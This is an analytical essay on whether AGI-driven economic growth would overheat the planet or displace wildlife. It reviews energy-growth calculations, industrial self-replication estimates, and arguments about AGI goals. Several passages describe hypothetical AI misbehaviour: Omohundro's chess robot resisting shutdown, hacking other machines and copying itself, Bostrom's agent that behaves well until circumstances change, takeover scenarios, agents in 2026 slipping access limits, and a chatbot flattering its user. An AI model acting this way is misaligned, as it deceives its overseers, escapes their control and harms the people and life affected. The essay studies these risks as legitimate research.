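In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for the first of these. AI systems that can do AI research add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that add to it again. Part of this is already happening. Anthropic reports that AI systems did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

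The loop speeds up or fades depending on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r* (a different *r* from the growth rate above). This is roughly the number of times software performance doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but if it is below 1, each round of improvement is weaker than the last because good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, AI would advance ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

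Several obstacles could slow or prevent an explosion. Experiments need computing power, and the limited data suggest that no explosion would happen if experiments need proportionally more of it as AI systems grow. Researchers could also run short of training data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They take full automation within a few years seriously but don't treat it as certain, so critics who attacked their supposed forecast for 2028 overstate their claim.

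An intelligence explosion of this kind would not heat the planet much by itself. Chan and colleagues focus on gains from software alone, which would let developers do more with the computers they already have. Energy use would soar only if people then built many more machines.

The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI systems contribute about as much as humans, total effort would grow far faster than before. Forethought calculates that making a century of technological progress in ten years would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. It considers progress that fast more likely than not, even allowing for slow experiments.

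Some of that progress would go into robots. The supply of workers has always limited how many machines are useful, because people had to build and run them. Robots that could replace nearly all skilled workers would remove this limit. They could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build power stations, so the industrial base could double repeatedly. Today's general-purpose robots are still far from this capability, and Forethought compares their dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person.

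### How fast factories could copy themselves

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by the physicist Damon Binder, calculates how fast a whole system of industries could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything it made. The calculation uses the equipment that each of 398 industries owns and US government tables that show what they buy from one another. For example, steelmaking needs ore, coal and electricity, machinery needs steel, and a new factory needs machinery and concrete.

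He assumes that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. In his main case, a robot body costs $30,000. He then adds complications one at a time. The lower figure in each row assumes that factories run as they do today, and the higher figure assumes that they run every hour of the week.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
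| Free labour | 0.61–1.38 | 6–14 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.56–1.26 | 7–15 months |
| Costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.45–0.95 | 9–18 months |
| Some output goes to people instead of new factories | 0.23–0.57 | 15–36 months |

These are continuous rates, so the lowest, 0.23, equals growth of 26% a year. Every industry in the calculation, including power generation, grows at the same rate, so energy use would grow as fast as the economy. At a rate of 0.23, energy use would reach the ten-kelvin mark in 29 years.

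Binder thinks most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, and argues that this amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. That goes a little too far, because an economist could accept full automation and still doubt that factory owners would reinvest enough, that governments would approve the mines and power lines, or that anybody would want the output. Binder's calculation of how fast factories could multiply assumes all three. He responds that competition makes restraint unstable, which he discussed on a Forethought podcast. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years.

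Energy may be the tightest constraint on growth. In a later part of the series, Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment would take to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The economy can grow only as fast as its slowest industry allows, and with current technology that is energy production. In the first part, he estimates that building enough to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Changing fuels would not remove the constraint. With factories staffed around the clock, switching to solar power and batteries would cut his estimated growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power would cut it to 0.50.

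In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect growth to speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before its growth rate doubles. One reader objected that they had underestimated how long a solar-powered automated factory would take to copy itself.

The waste-heat calculation extrapolates a long way from all these estimates. Energy use would have to double almost ten times to reach 870 times today's level, and Binder's estimates of how much harder mining would become cover only the first several doublings. His figures make very fast growth over a few doublings plausible if full automation arrives, but they are weak evidence about the tenth.

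People have been wrong about accelerating growth before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. On their curve, population is proportional to 1/(*t*\* − *t*), so it doubles ever faster and becomes infinite at the date *t*\*, which they put at Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of publication, as families had fewer children.

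### Boiling point in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same kind of arithmetic to AI. They calculate the time until energy use reaches a given limit as *t* = *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use has to multiply. Their "Kelvin limit" is the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. Reaching it would take a roughly 22,000-fold increase in energy use, so *k* is about 10. That would take 1,000 years at 1% annual growth, but 67 years at 15%, which the paper describes as "growth rates currently demonstrated by AI infrastructure".

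The 15% growth rate comes from data centres, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to the world's total energy use, starting at 633 exajoules a year. Data centres' electricity is about 0.3% of that. The growth rate of a small, booming industry is weak evidence of how fast energy use will grow in farms, steelworks and lorries. Nachtrieb and Smith's own computer simulation uses a separate rate of 2% for everything other than AI.

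They also attribute all of this electricity to AI, but their growth figures come from a chart of worldwide data-centre capacity. The 1.5% of global electricity they give as AI's share in 2024 is what all data centres used.

The corrected calculation starts from the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 and assumes that only their use grows, at 15% a year. Data centres would then reach the ten-kelvin mark in about 91 years instead of 48, and the Kelvin limit in about 106 years instead of 67. They would take the first 42 years just to match the amount of energy the whole world uses today. To reach the Kelvin limit, their electricity use would have to increase almost eight million times.

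Another slip has the opposite effect. Getting *k* = 10 requires a starting temperature of 255 K, which is what the Earth's surface would be without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K shortens the 67 years to 62. A planet 10 K warmer would already be a disaster for most wildlife, so the boiling point of water is a very lenient limit.

The paper shows well how exponential growth can use up an enormous stock. The deuterium in seawater, a possible fuel for fusion power, would last about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew at 15% a year, it would run out in about 147 years. The planet would have boiled long before then, so running out of fuel would not prevent overheating if fusion worked.

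Nachtrieb and Smith say several things could slow AI's growth well before then, including electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if the growth continues. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from that step, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### The 6.5-year countdown

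A much more urgent figure comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They write that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. Readers could easily take this as a forecast about AI, given the title. The calculation has three steps:

1. The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming.
2. Warming the Earth by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10²³.
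3. The Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, which gives 6.5 years.

The yearly gain in the third step is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. Zhu and Zhu put it at 1.36 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of it by holding in heat that came from the Sun. The calculation does not include AI's waste heat, which Zhu and Zhu call "currently a minor factor".

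The heat that data centres release adds very little to global warming. The 485 TWh they use in a year comes to about 0.0001 watts per square metre, less than a ten-thousandth of Earth's energy imbalance. By Zhu and Zhu's arithmetic, removing that heat would postpone the deadline by less than five hours. The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply data centres warms the planet far more.

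The paper also claims that uncontrolled growth in AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Even five years would require an extra 0.4 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole period. That is ten times the heat from all the energy the world now uses, and about 3,700 times the heat from data centres. Nobody could build enough power stations to produce that much heat in five years.

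Zhu and Zhu also describe the imbalance as the sum of human waste heat, AI's waste heat and the savings AI makes possible, so they expect AI to cool the planet partly by making the economy less wasteful. But people's direct waste heat is only about 3% as large as the imbalance, so eliminating all of it would barely reduce the imbalance. Energy savings help the climate mainly when they reduce the burning of fossil fuels.

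The 6.5-year countdown may be too short, since it implies warming of almost half a degree per decade, faster than the roughly quarter of a degree that climate scientists have measured recently. Zhu and Zhu's claim that crossing 1.5 °C would trigger an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem is also doubtful. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because the risks increase as the planet warms, and 2024 was already warmer than that without any such collapse. The countdown is a rough estimate of when long-term warming will pass that target, and it would be the same if nobody had invented AI.

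### Solar power

All the figures so far assume that the energy comes from sources such as coal or uranium, which would otherwise have kept it stored. Sunlight reaches the Earth anyway, so the first part of *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe".

Balbi and Lingam show that solar power also adds some heat to the planet. Solar panels are dark, so they absorb some light that the ground or clouds would have reflected into space. If the Earth reflects 30% of sunlight and a perfectly black panel reflects none, the extra heat is 30% of the energy the panel absorbs. Replacing fuels with such panels would then cut the heating by 70%. That would delay the thresholds by about 120 years at 1% growth, but by less than nine years at 15%.

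Real panels do worse, because they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. A black panel would then add 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A power station that burns fuel releases about 2.5 to 3 units, counting the electricity itself, so solar power still adds less heat. The comparison also depends on what the panels cover, since they add more heat over pale desert than over dark forest.

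An economy running on solar power would run out of land before it overheated the planet. In Balbi and Lingam's model, black panels would have to cover about 34% of the Earth's surface to cause ten kelvin of warming, but land makes up only 29%. Wild ecosystems on land would have disappeared under the panels by then, whatever the temperature.

### Efficiency

Greater efficiency can only delay the limit unless efficiency keeps improving. If the economy released a tenth as much heat for the same output, growth would bring the heat back to its earlier level in 231 years at 1% a year, or in 16 years at 15%.

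Efficiency that improves every year lowers the growth rate of energy use. If an economy grows by 15% a year and its energy use per unit of output falls by 5% a year, its total energy use grows by about 9% a year. The time to warm the planet by ten kelvin then rises from 48 years to 77. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, find that past rates of productivity growth could support economic and population growth totalling 1.2% a year. That is far below the rates in Binder's table.

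Computing has more room to improve its energy efficiency than most activities. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Zhu and Zhu report that today's chips typically release 100,000 times as much. If engineers could close that gap, computing could grow at 15% a year for 82 years without using more electricity. But no one knows how to get close to the minimum at useful speeds, and no similar gap exists for smelting steel or pumping water.

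### Industry in space

Moving industry off the planet would stop its heat from warming the Earth. Cooling is harder in space, because without air or water to carry heat away, machines can only radiate it. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 920 watts per square metre if both sides face empty space. A one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of just over a square kilometre. Today's data centres together use about 55 gigawatts on average, so moving all of them would take about 60 square kilometres of radiators.

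Putting data centres in orbit is a huge engineering project, but physics does not forbid it. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu treat orbit as a useful way to keep heat away from Earth, as long as each data centre runs long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. Within months they changed their minds, arguing in a second paper that cooling and launches rule out orbital data centres at any meaningful scale.

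The benefit also depends on where people or machines use the energy. If satellites collected sunlight that would have missed the Earth and beamed the power down, that power would warm the planet as much as the same amount of energy from a nuclear reactor. The work that uses the energy would have to move into space to avoid this heating. Growth would also face limits there. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use growing at 15% a year would equal the Sun's entire output after about 204 years.

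A civilisation could instead offset its waste heat by blocking some sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in orbit, an approach Balbi and Lingam mention. To cancel 35 watts per square metre, it would have to block about 15% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. The average temperature could stay the same, but plants would get less light.

### What the limit leaves open

Balbi and Lingam see three broad paths for a civilisation whose energy use is growing exponentially. It can keep growing until it destroys the conditions it lives in, stop growing or shrink, or move into space. Their equations give no basis for favouring one over the others.

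The equations show that energy use on Earth cannot grow by 15% a year for fifty years while the biosphere stays much as it is, if fuels or nuclear power supply the energy and nobody blocks sunlight. Someone who predicts such growth and says nature will be fine has to explain which of these conditions would change. The calculation would still hold if an AGI invented machines that nobody has imagined.

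AGI would not necessarily overheat the planet. Growth might end after three doublings because there aren't enough power lines, or because people vote to stop it. Depending on their goals, AGI systems might have no use for so much energy, or might want it enough to accept the heat.

Whoever had to decide might get little warning. If energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would have warmed the Earth by only about 2.6 K ten years before the warming reached 10 K.

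## Inferring the effect on other life from an AGI's likely goals

The goals of the AGI systems running an economy would partly determine how much energy it used and how much land it left alone. Nobody knows what those goals would be. Several writers think not knowing matters less than it seems, because almost any goal would lead an AGI to take the land and energy that wild species need. Others argue that machines would have good reasons to keep the planet alive.

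*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers manage to give it the goal they intended, you can look at who they are and what they want. If they build it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Even if you know neither its designers' intentions nor its origins, you can still use instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as energy, materials and the agent's own survival, would serve nearly any goal.

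### From a chess robot to a rainforest

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a powerful robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computers would help it play better, so it would break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". This behaviour would follow from the goal once the robot could plan well enough, even though nobody had programmed it. He lists space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal.

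Applied to wildlife, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI has a goal that it can achieve more fully, or more surely, with more energy and matter.
2. The goal gives no weight to wild plants and animals.
3. Wild plants and animals occupy land, water and sunlight that the AGI could use.
4. The AGI is able to take these things, and gains more than it spends by doing so.
5. So it takes them, and wild populations shrink or disappear.

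An AGI with a modest goal might still seek extra resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. However, he says this follows only if the agent has nothing better to do and can acquire the resources without giving up anything it cares about. An agent designed to stop at 99% certainty would put the paperclips in a box and finish.

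Omohundro gives a more general reason to expect relentless agents. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever and gain nothing. He argues that self-improving systems would remove such inconsistencies in their preferences, because others could exploit them, and would end up acting as if they were maximising a single measure of success. Bostrom replies that an agent loses little by staying inconsistent if nobody is around to exploit it. Consistency also doesn't determine what an agent prefers, so an agent could consistently prefer a world in which it changes very little.

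The second step, indifference, draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore care only about calculating digits of pi. But the thesis concerns what is possible, and doesn't show that an AGI trained largely on human writing would be indifferent to whales. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might be able to prevent them.

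Bostrom also qualifies the fourth step. An agent may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort if it lacks technology that makes them easy to gather, and one that arrives late may find that rivals have already taken everything. He adds that the means an agent would seek are predictable but its specific actions are not, which is another example of Vingean uncertainty. An assessor might infer from instrumental convergence that an AGI would look for more energy, but not whether it would build its power stations in the Amazon or on the Moon.

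### The easy call

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the argument famous in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separate "easy calls" from "hard calls". *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, describes the date on which dangerous AI will arrive as a hard call. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready in six years. Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the easy call as the claim that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

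Another page on the website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, gives the most likely outcome as an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares tells the podcaster Nate Hagens that even people in the remote Amazon would die, because most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world and people can survive only a narrow range of conditions. Most wild animals also need a narrow range of conditions, though not always the same one.

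In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes two ways the Earth's surface could become uninhabitable. An AGI could burn living things for fuel, or it could surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Waste heat from industry would make it too hot instead. Forests would not survive any of these, so his prediction doesn't depend on which one happens. But some microbes deep underground live on chemical energy from the rock, and could survive beneath a frozen surface for a very long time unless the AGI took the planet apart.

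The biosphere is worth less as fuel than Soares's argument suggests. He recalls, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land, but all the living matter on Earth contains only about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days. An AGI could burn a forest only once, and within weeks sunlight on the same ground would have supplied more energy than the trees.

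The outcome is harder to predict than ice melting in hot water, because physicists have tested the laws behind melting many times, while nobody has watched a superintelligence pursue a goal. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to each of four conditions, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold: AGI systems gain control, they have open-ended goals, they don't care about other life, and they expand on Earth before going elsewhere. The chance that all four hold is then about 41%. Soares would reply that the outcome has several independent causes, so it would still happen if one argument failed. But some of those causes apply only to humans. For example, an AGI might kill people to stop them from building a rival AGI, but it wouldn't have that reason to kill beetles or whales, because they can't build one.

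### What people did to other species

Humans are the only example so far of a species much more intelligent than the rest. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls humans the most consequential species in the Earth's history by virtually any measure of immediate ecological impact. The total mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it once was, and livestock now outweigh them roughly fourteen to one.

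Most of this happened without any wish to harm the animals. Whalers and hunters killed on purpose, but farmers who drained marshes to grow wheat weren't trying to kill frogs, and sailors didn't intend the rats on their ships to wipe out island birds. The precedent therefore supports an important part of the argument from goals, that indifference is enough to do enormous damage.

A species can survive because people find it useful or like it. Soares points out that horse numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. Cows are still common because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something people would rather have. He expects a capable AGI to be able to replace people with something it would rather have, and it could presumably do the same with cows.

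The comparison fails in one respect, because people need food and an AGI would not. People depend on soil organisms and pollinating insects, so they can't destroy too much of nature without going hungry. An AGI running on electricity would not have that restraint. On the other hand, people take up so much land mainly because they have to grow food. A wheat field typically turns less than 1% of the sunlight it receives into food, whereas a solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. Machines could therefore get the same energy from less than a twentieth of the land.

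People also came to value wild nature, and set aside parks for animals that earn them little or nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is poor evidence about AGI. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page on the book's website, they argue that the wish to conserve nature is a peculiar product of human history that an AGI would be unlikely to share. Even people apply it selectively. They campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention, and many people would gladly get rid of malaria mosquitoes.

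Humans are the only precedent, which is a very small sample, and they have existed for a short time. Klotz notes that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthesising microbes, for about three billion. He argues that general intelligence may endanger whichever species has it, and that a well-aligned AGI would inherit the problem. If an AGI destroyed itself, microbes would be among the most likely survivors. But their long record doesn't show that they could survive an AGI that lasted, because nothing in the past three billion years has tried to use the whole planet.

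### Selection among machines

Remmelt Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry make a stronger claim, called substrate-needs convergence. They think the AGI's original goals hardly matter, because machines that maintain themselves would come under evolutionary pressure to make the Earth unliveable for organisms. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, states that any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life. Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, sets out the reasoning:

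1. An AGI consists of parts that wear out, so it has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make replacements.
2. The parts and their software change over time, and each version has side effects on its surroundings.
3. If a version's side effects happen to help factories make more of it, that version becomes more common.
4. Computer hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than organisms, and needs different conditions.
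5. The AGI can't detect and correct every side effect, so its surroundings drift towards what hardware needs.

Ellen uses a parasite to explain how small parts could redirect the more capable system that contains them. *Toxoplasma* infects a rat's brain and makes the smell of cat urine attractive, so the rat approaches a cat and the cat eats it, which lets the parasite reproduce. Being far more capable than the parasite doesn't protect the rat. Faulty computer parts could change an AGI's behaviour in a similar way. If engineers removed every fault they could see, only the faults they missed would spread. Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

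Readers who discussed *What if alignment is not enough*, Will Petillo's summary of the theory, mostly agreed that the theory's weak point is its assumption that holding back these evolutionary forces always takes more control than any system could have. Petillo did not try to prove this in his summary. When a reader asked for the proof, one of the theory's defenders answered that people would first need to spend time understanding the shape of the argument.

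Critics also deny that small errors have to accumulate. Engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups, and an AGI could make many copies of its software, compare them constantly and shut down any that had changed. Ellen accepts that this works for individual bits of data but not for complex faults that emerge when many parts interact. Another defender cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite layers of inspection. That accident shows that control sometimes fails, but the theory requires failures to keep building up even after people find them, and aviation has generally become safer as investigators learned from accidents.

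Timing is another difficulty. One commenter suspected that the proof, if it exists, covers infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Defenders deny this and cite the 500-year figure, but Ellen reports that figure as Landry's estimate and gives no calculation. Either way, the theory is of little use for predicting what will happen by 2100.

The theory also requires that harsh conditions help machines multiply, not just that machines can tolerate them. Chips run less efficiently when they are hot, and the factories that make them need clean air and very pure water. Dry air without oxygen might suit metal parts, though, because they would rust less. Which way machines would push the climate is therefore an engineering question that the theory doesn't resolve.

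Selection among competing AGI-run companies may be more likely than evolution among computer parts. If one company cleared land faster than the others, it could end up controlling most of the economy, even if no part mutated.

### Arguments that machines would want a living planet

James Lovelock also started from the physical needs of machines but reached the opposite conclusion. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he expected electronic beings to become far more intelligent than people and take over from them, but still to need a cool Earth, as organic life does. Lovelock had long argued that living things regulate the planet's temperature, partly by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air, so he expected the new beings to protect the living world out of self-interest.

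An AGI that needed a cool planet might not need living things to cool it. It could shade the Earth from orbit, which would also leave more sunlight for machines in space, or move its hardware away from the planet. Plants and microbes affect the carbon balance mostly over long periods, and machines might be able to do the same work faster. Even if Lovelock was right, his argument applies only to the organisms that do the cooling, mostly plants and microbes, so animals such as elephants could still die out.

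The environmental journalist Andrew Revkin proposed another reason in 2026. He argues that AI needs energy and information, and that a living planet will always contain more information than a dead one because evolution keeps producing new forms. He suggests that people could try to persuade AI systems to keep the biosphere thriving and conserve *Homo sapiens* as part of it.

Revkin tested the idea on Google's Gemini chatbot, which raised serious objections. Evolution may produce new information too slowly to interest a fast machine. An AGI that had sequenced and modelled every species might see no further use for the originals. It might also gain more from the energy it could collect by clearing ecosystems than from the information it would lose. When Revkin questioned these points, the chatbot moved much closer to his view, but this is weak evidence for that view because chatbots often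 agree with their users.

A curious AGI might not need living ecosystems if it could learn what it wanted from simulations. If ecosystems are too chaotic to predict without observing them, a living forest would remain worth studying. But the AGI might not need many forests, since a biologist can learn a great deal from seed banks, frozen tissue and a few well-chosen reserves. It might preserve one example of each habitat and build on the rest. Curiosity could also lead it to run experiments that any ethics committee would reject.

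### The price of leaving the Earth alone

An AGI that had no use for living things might still spare them because it would give up so little by doing so. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in 2025, instead estimates how long sparing people would delay an AGI's expansion into space. Because the universe is expanding, the AGI would lose access to some distant galaxies for every month it waited. Keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even preserving the Earth from catastrophic damage would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

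In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar estimate. He points out that a trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and that people already spend much more than that on the environment and on many other things that bring them no material benefit. An AGI with mixed motives, like those people have, might care at least that much about the species it developed alongside.

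Yudkowsky answers that a favour isn't likely just because it takes few resources. A billionaire could give $77 to any stranger without noticing, but most strangers don't receive it. Soares adds that making an AGI care even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, would be almost as hard as making it care properly. He also thinks an AGI might fulfil a slight concern for people by replacing them with something it liked better.

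Redwood Research describes several reasons an AGI that cared about life might still fail to protect it. The AGI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. It might be racing rival AGI systems to expand, and would lose ground if it paused to protect the Earth. Or protecting life might be such a low priority that the AGI never did it. Christiano regards conflict between AI systems as the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover.

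These estimates are less reassuring for wildlife than for people. Redwood Research points out that an AGI with only a slight concern for humans might keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere, because sheltering people takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that expanding industry would kill people incidentally, since they would fight back, but wild animals could not organise resistance. Their best hope might be that people survived with enough influence to ask for forests to be preserved.

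The calculation also assumes that an AGI can use resources from space. Until it could easily move industry off the Earth, the planet would make up nearly all of its resources instead of a billionth of them. Much of the danger to wild ecosystems would come in this early period, when leaving land alone would mean giving up a larger share of the AGI's resources than it would later.

### Whether an AGI would have the power

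All the predictions so far assume that AGI systems could decide how to use the land. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, objected in 2026 that intelligence is not power. The best chess player in a country doesn't usually govern it, and even a very good plan for a mine needs money, permits, machinery and people willing to carry it out. This is a good objection to the assumption that intelligence automatically leads to control of the planet.

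This argument is less convincing over longer periods. A single human is no match for a bear, but people gained power over bears by cooperating and accumulating knowledge. Large numbers of AGI systems could do both. They might not even have to seize power, because company directors could hand it to them one decision at a time to make more money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that such a handover would be slow. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They also doubt that a system like the chess robot would ever get important responsibilities, because one that pursued its instructions without common sense would fail in small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. They think people could keep control with familiar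 methods, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access.

Judging a system by its record in small jobs works well when its faults show up early. But Bostrom warns that an agent might promote human welfare for as long as this was the best way to reach its goal, and then change its behaviour when circumstances changed. A good record in small jobs would not rule that out. The agents that surprised their developers in 2026 also show that limits on access can fail, although what they did was far short of running an economy.

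If people do keep control, the effect on wildlife depends on human values and politics, as it does now, but people will have more powerful tools. AGI could help them produce cheap meat without animals and return pasture to forest. It could also help them open mines in places that are too expensive to reach today. People who want to end the suffering of wild animals might even redesign entire food webs. Yudkowsky and Soares mention screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals from the inside, and ask whether people with advanced technology would leave them as they are.

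| Argument | Premise it needs | Evidence that would bear on it | People | Wild animals | Microbes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | AGI is indifferent to life, has open-ended goals and can take what it needs | Whether trained AI systems seek resources that their tasks don't require | Die out | Die out | Deep ones survive unless the AGI dismantles the planet |
| Human precedent | AGI would treat other species roughly as people have | How wildlife fares on land that AI systems manage | Lose control, and may survive if useful or liked | Decline sharply | Mostly survive |
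| Substrate-needs convergence | No system can control the selection of its own parts | Whether faults accumulate in factories that maintain themselves | Die out | Die out | Die out |
| Lovelock's *Novacene* | Machines need living things to keep the Earth cool | Whether machines could cool the planet more cheaply without them | Survive without being in charge | Uncertain | Survive |
| Revkin's hypothesis | No simulation can replace a living planet | How well models predict ecosystems they haven't seen | Survive as a conserved species | Survive, perhaps only in reserves | Survive |
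| Low cost of sparing life | AGI cares slightly and isn't racing rivals | Whether AI systems keep minor values under pressure | Probably survive | Survive if it cares about them too | Survive |
| People keep control | Institutions limit what AI systems can do | How much authority companies and governments give to AI systems | Survive | Depends on human choices | Survive |

### Room for wild ecosystems in 2100

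Test question (c) is whether an economy run by AGI would leave room for wild ecosystems in 2100. An assessor can't work out an AGI's goals from any of these arguments, but can calculate how much land different rates of growth would take. A large solar farm produces roughly 10 watts of electricity per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. At that rate, supplying all the energy the world uses today would take about two million square kilometres, or 1.4% of Earth's land. The table assumes that energy use grows steadily from 2026 and that solar farms on land supply all of it.

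| Yearly growth in energy use | Energy use in 2100 compared with today | Share of land under solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 times | 3% |
| 2% | 4 times | 6% |
| 4% | 18 times | 25% |
| 6% | 75 times | All of it, and slightly more |

At 2% growth, the solar farms would take much less land than agriculture does now. If machines had replaced people and no longer needed agricultural land, wild land could expand. At 4%, the effect would depend on where the AGI built the solar farms. It could spare most forests by first covering deserts, which make up roughly a fifth of the land, though this would harm the species that live there. At 6%, the solar farms would leave no room on land. At 26% a year, Binder's slowest rate for an automated economy, they would fill the land in less than twenty years.

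Nuclear power would change the answer, because it takes up very little land. After growth of 6% a year until 2100, it would release about 3 watts of waste heat per square metre, enough to warm the planet by a little over 2 °C in the long run, including climate feedbacks. The mines and factories using the energy would still need space, which the table leaves out.

The share of plant growth available to wild species would change in much the same way as the share of land. People now take about 30% of plant growth. Solar farms covering a quarter of the land would take little more if they were in the Sahara, where hardly anything grows, but a great deal more if they were in the Congo basin.

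The answer to (c) therefore depends on how fast energy use on Earth grows and on what the AGI values. If energy use grew by no more than about 2% a year, wild ecosystems would probably keep substantial room in 2100 whatever the AGI's goals, provided it had no other reason to clear the land. If energy use grew by 6% or more a year and came from solar farms on land, they would keep it only if the AGI valued them enough to stop building. Between those rates, even a slight preference for wild forests could make a large difference, because an AGI could satisfy it by building elsewhere.

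## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

No AGI has run an economy, so there is no record from which to calculate how one would treat people or wildlife. Researchers have instead asked people to estimate the probabilities. Nobody can check an expert's 3% chance of human extinction the way meteorologists can check a 3% chance of rain against thousands of past forecasts.

### The tournament of 2022

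The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results, counts 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results, gives the two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.)

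Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then compared answers in teams of either superforecasters or experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the institute gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

In the AI questions, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table gives the median, or middle, answer in each group.

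| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
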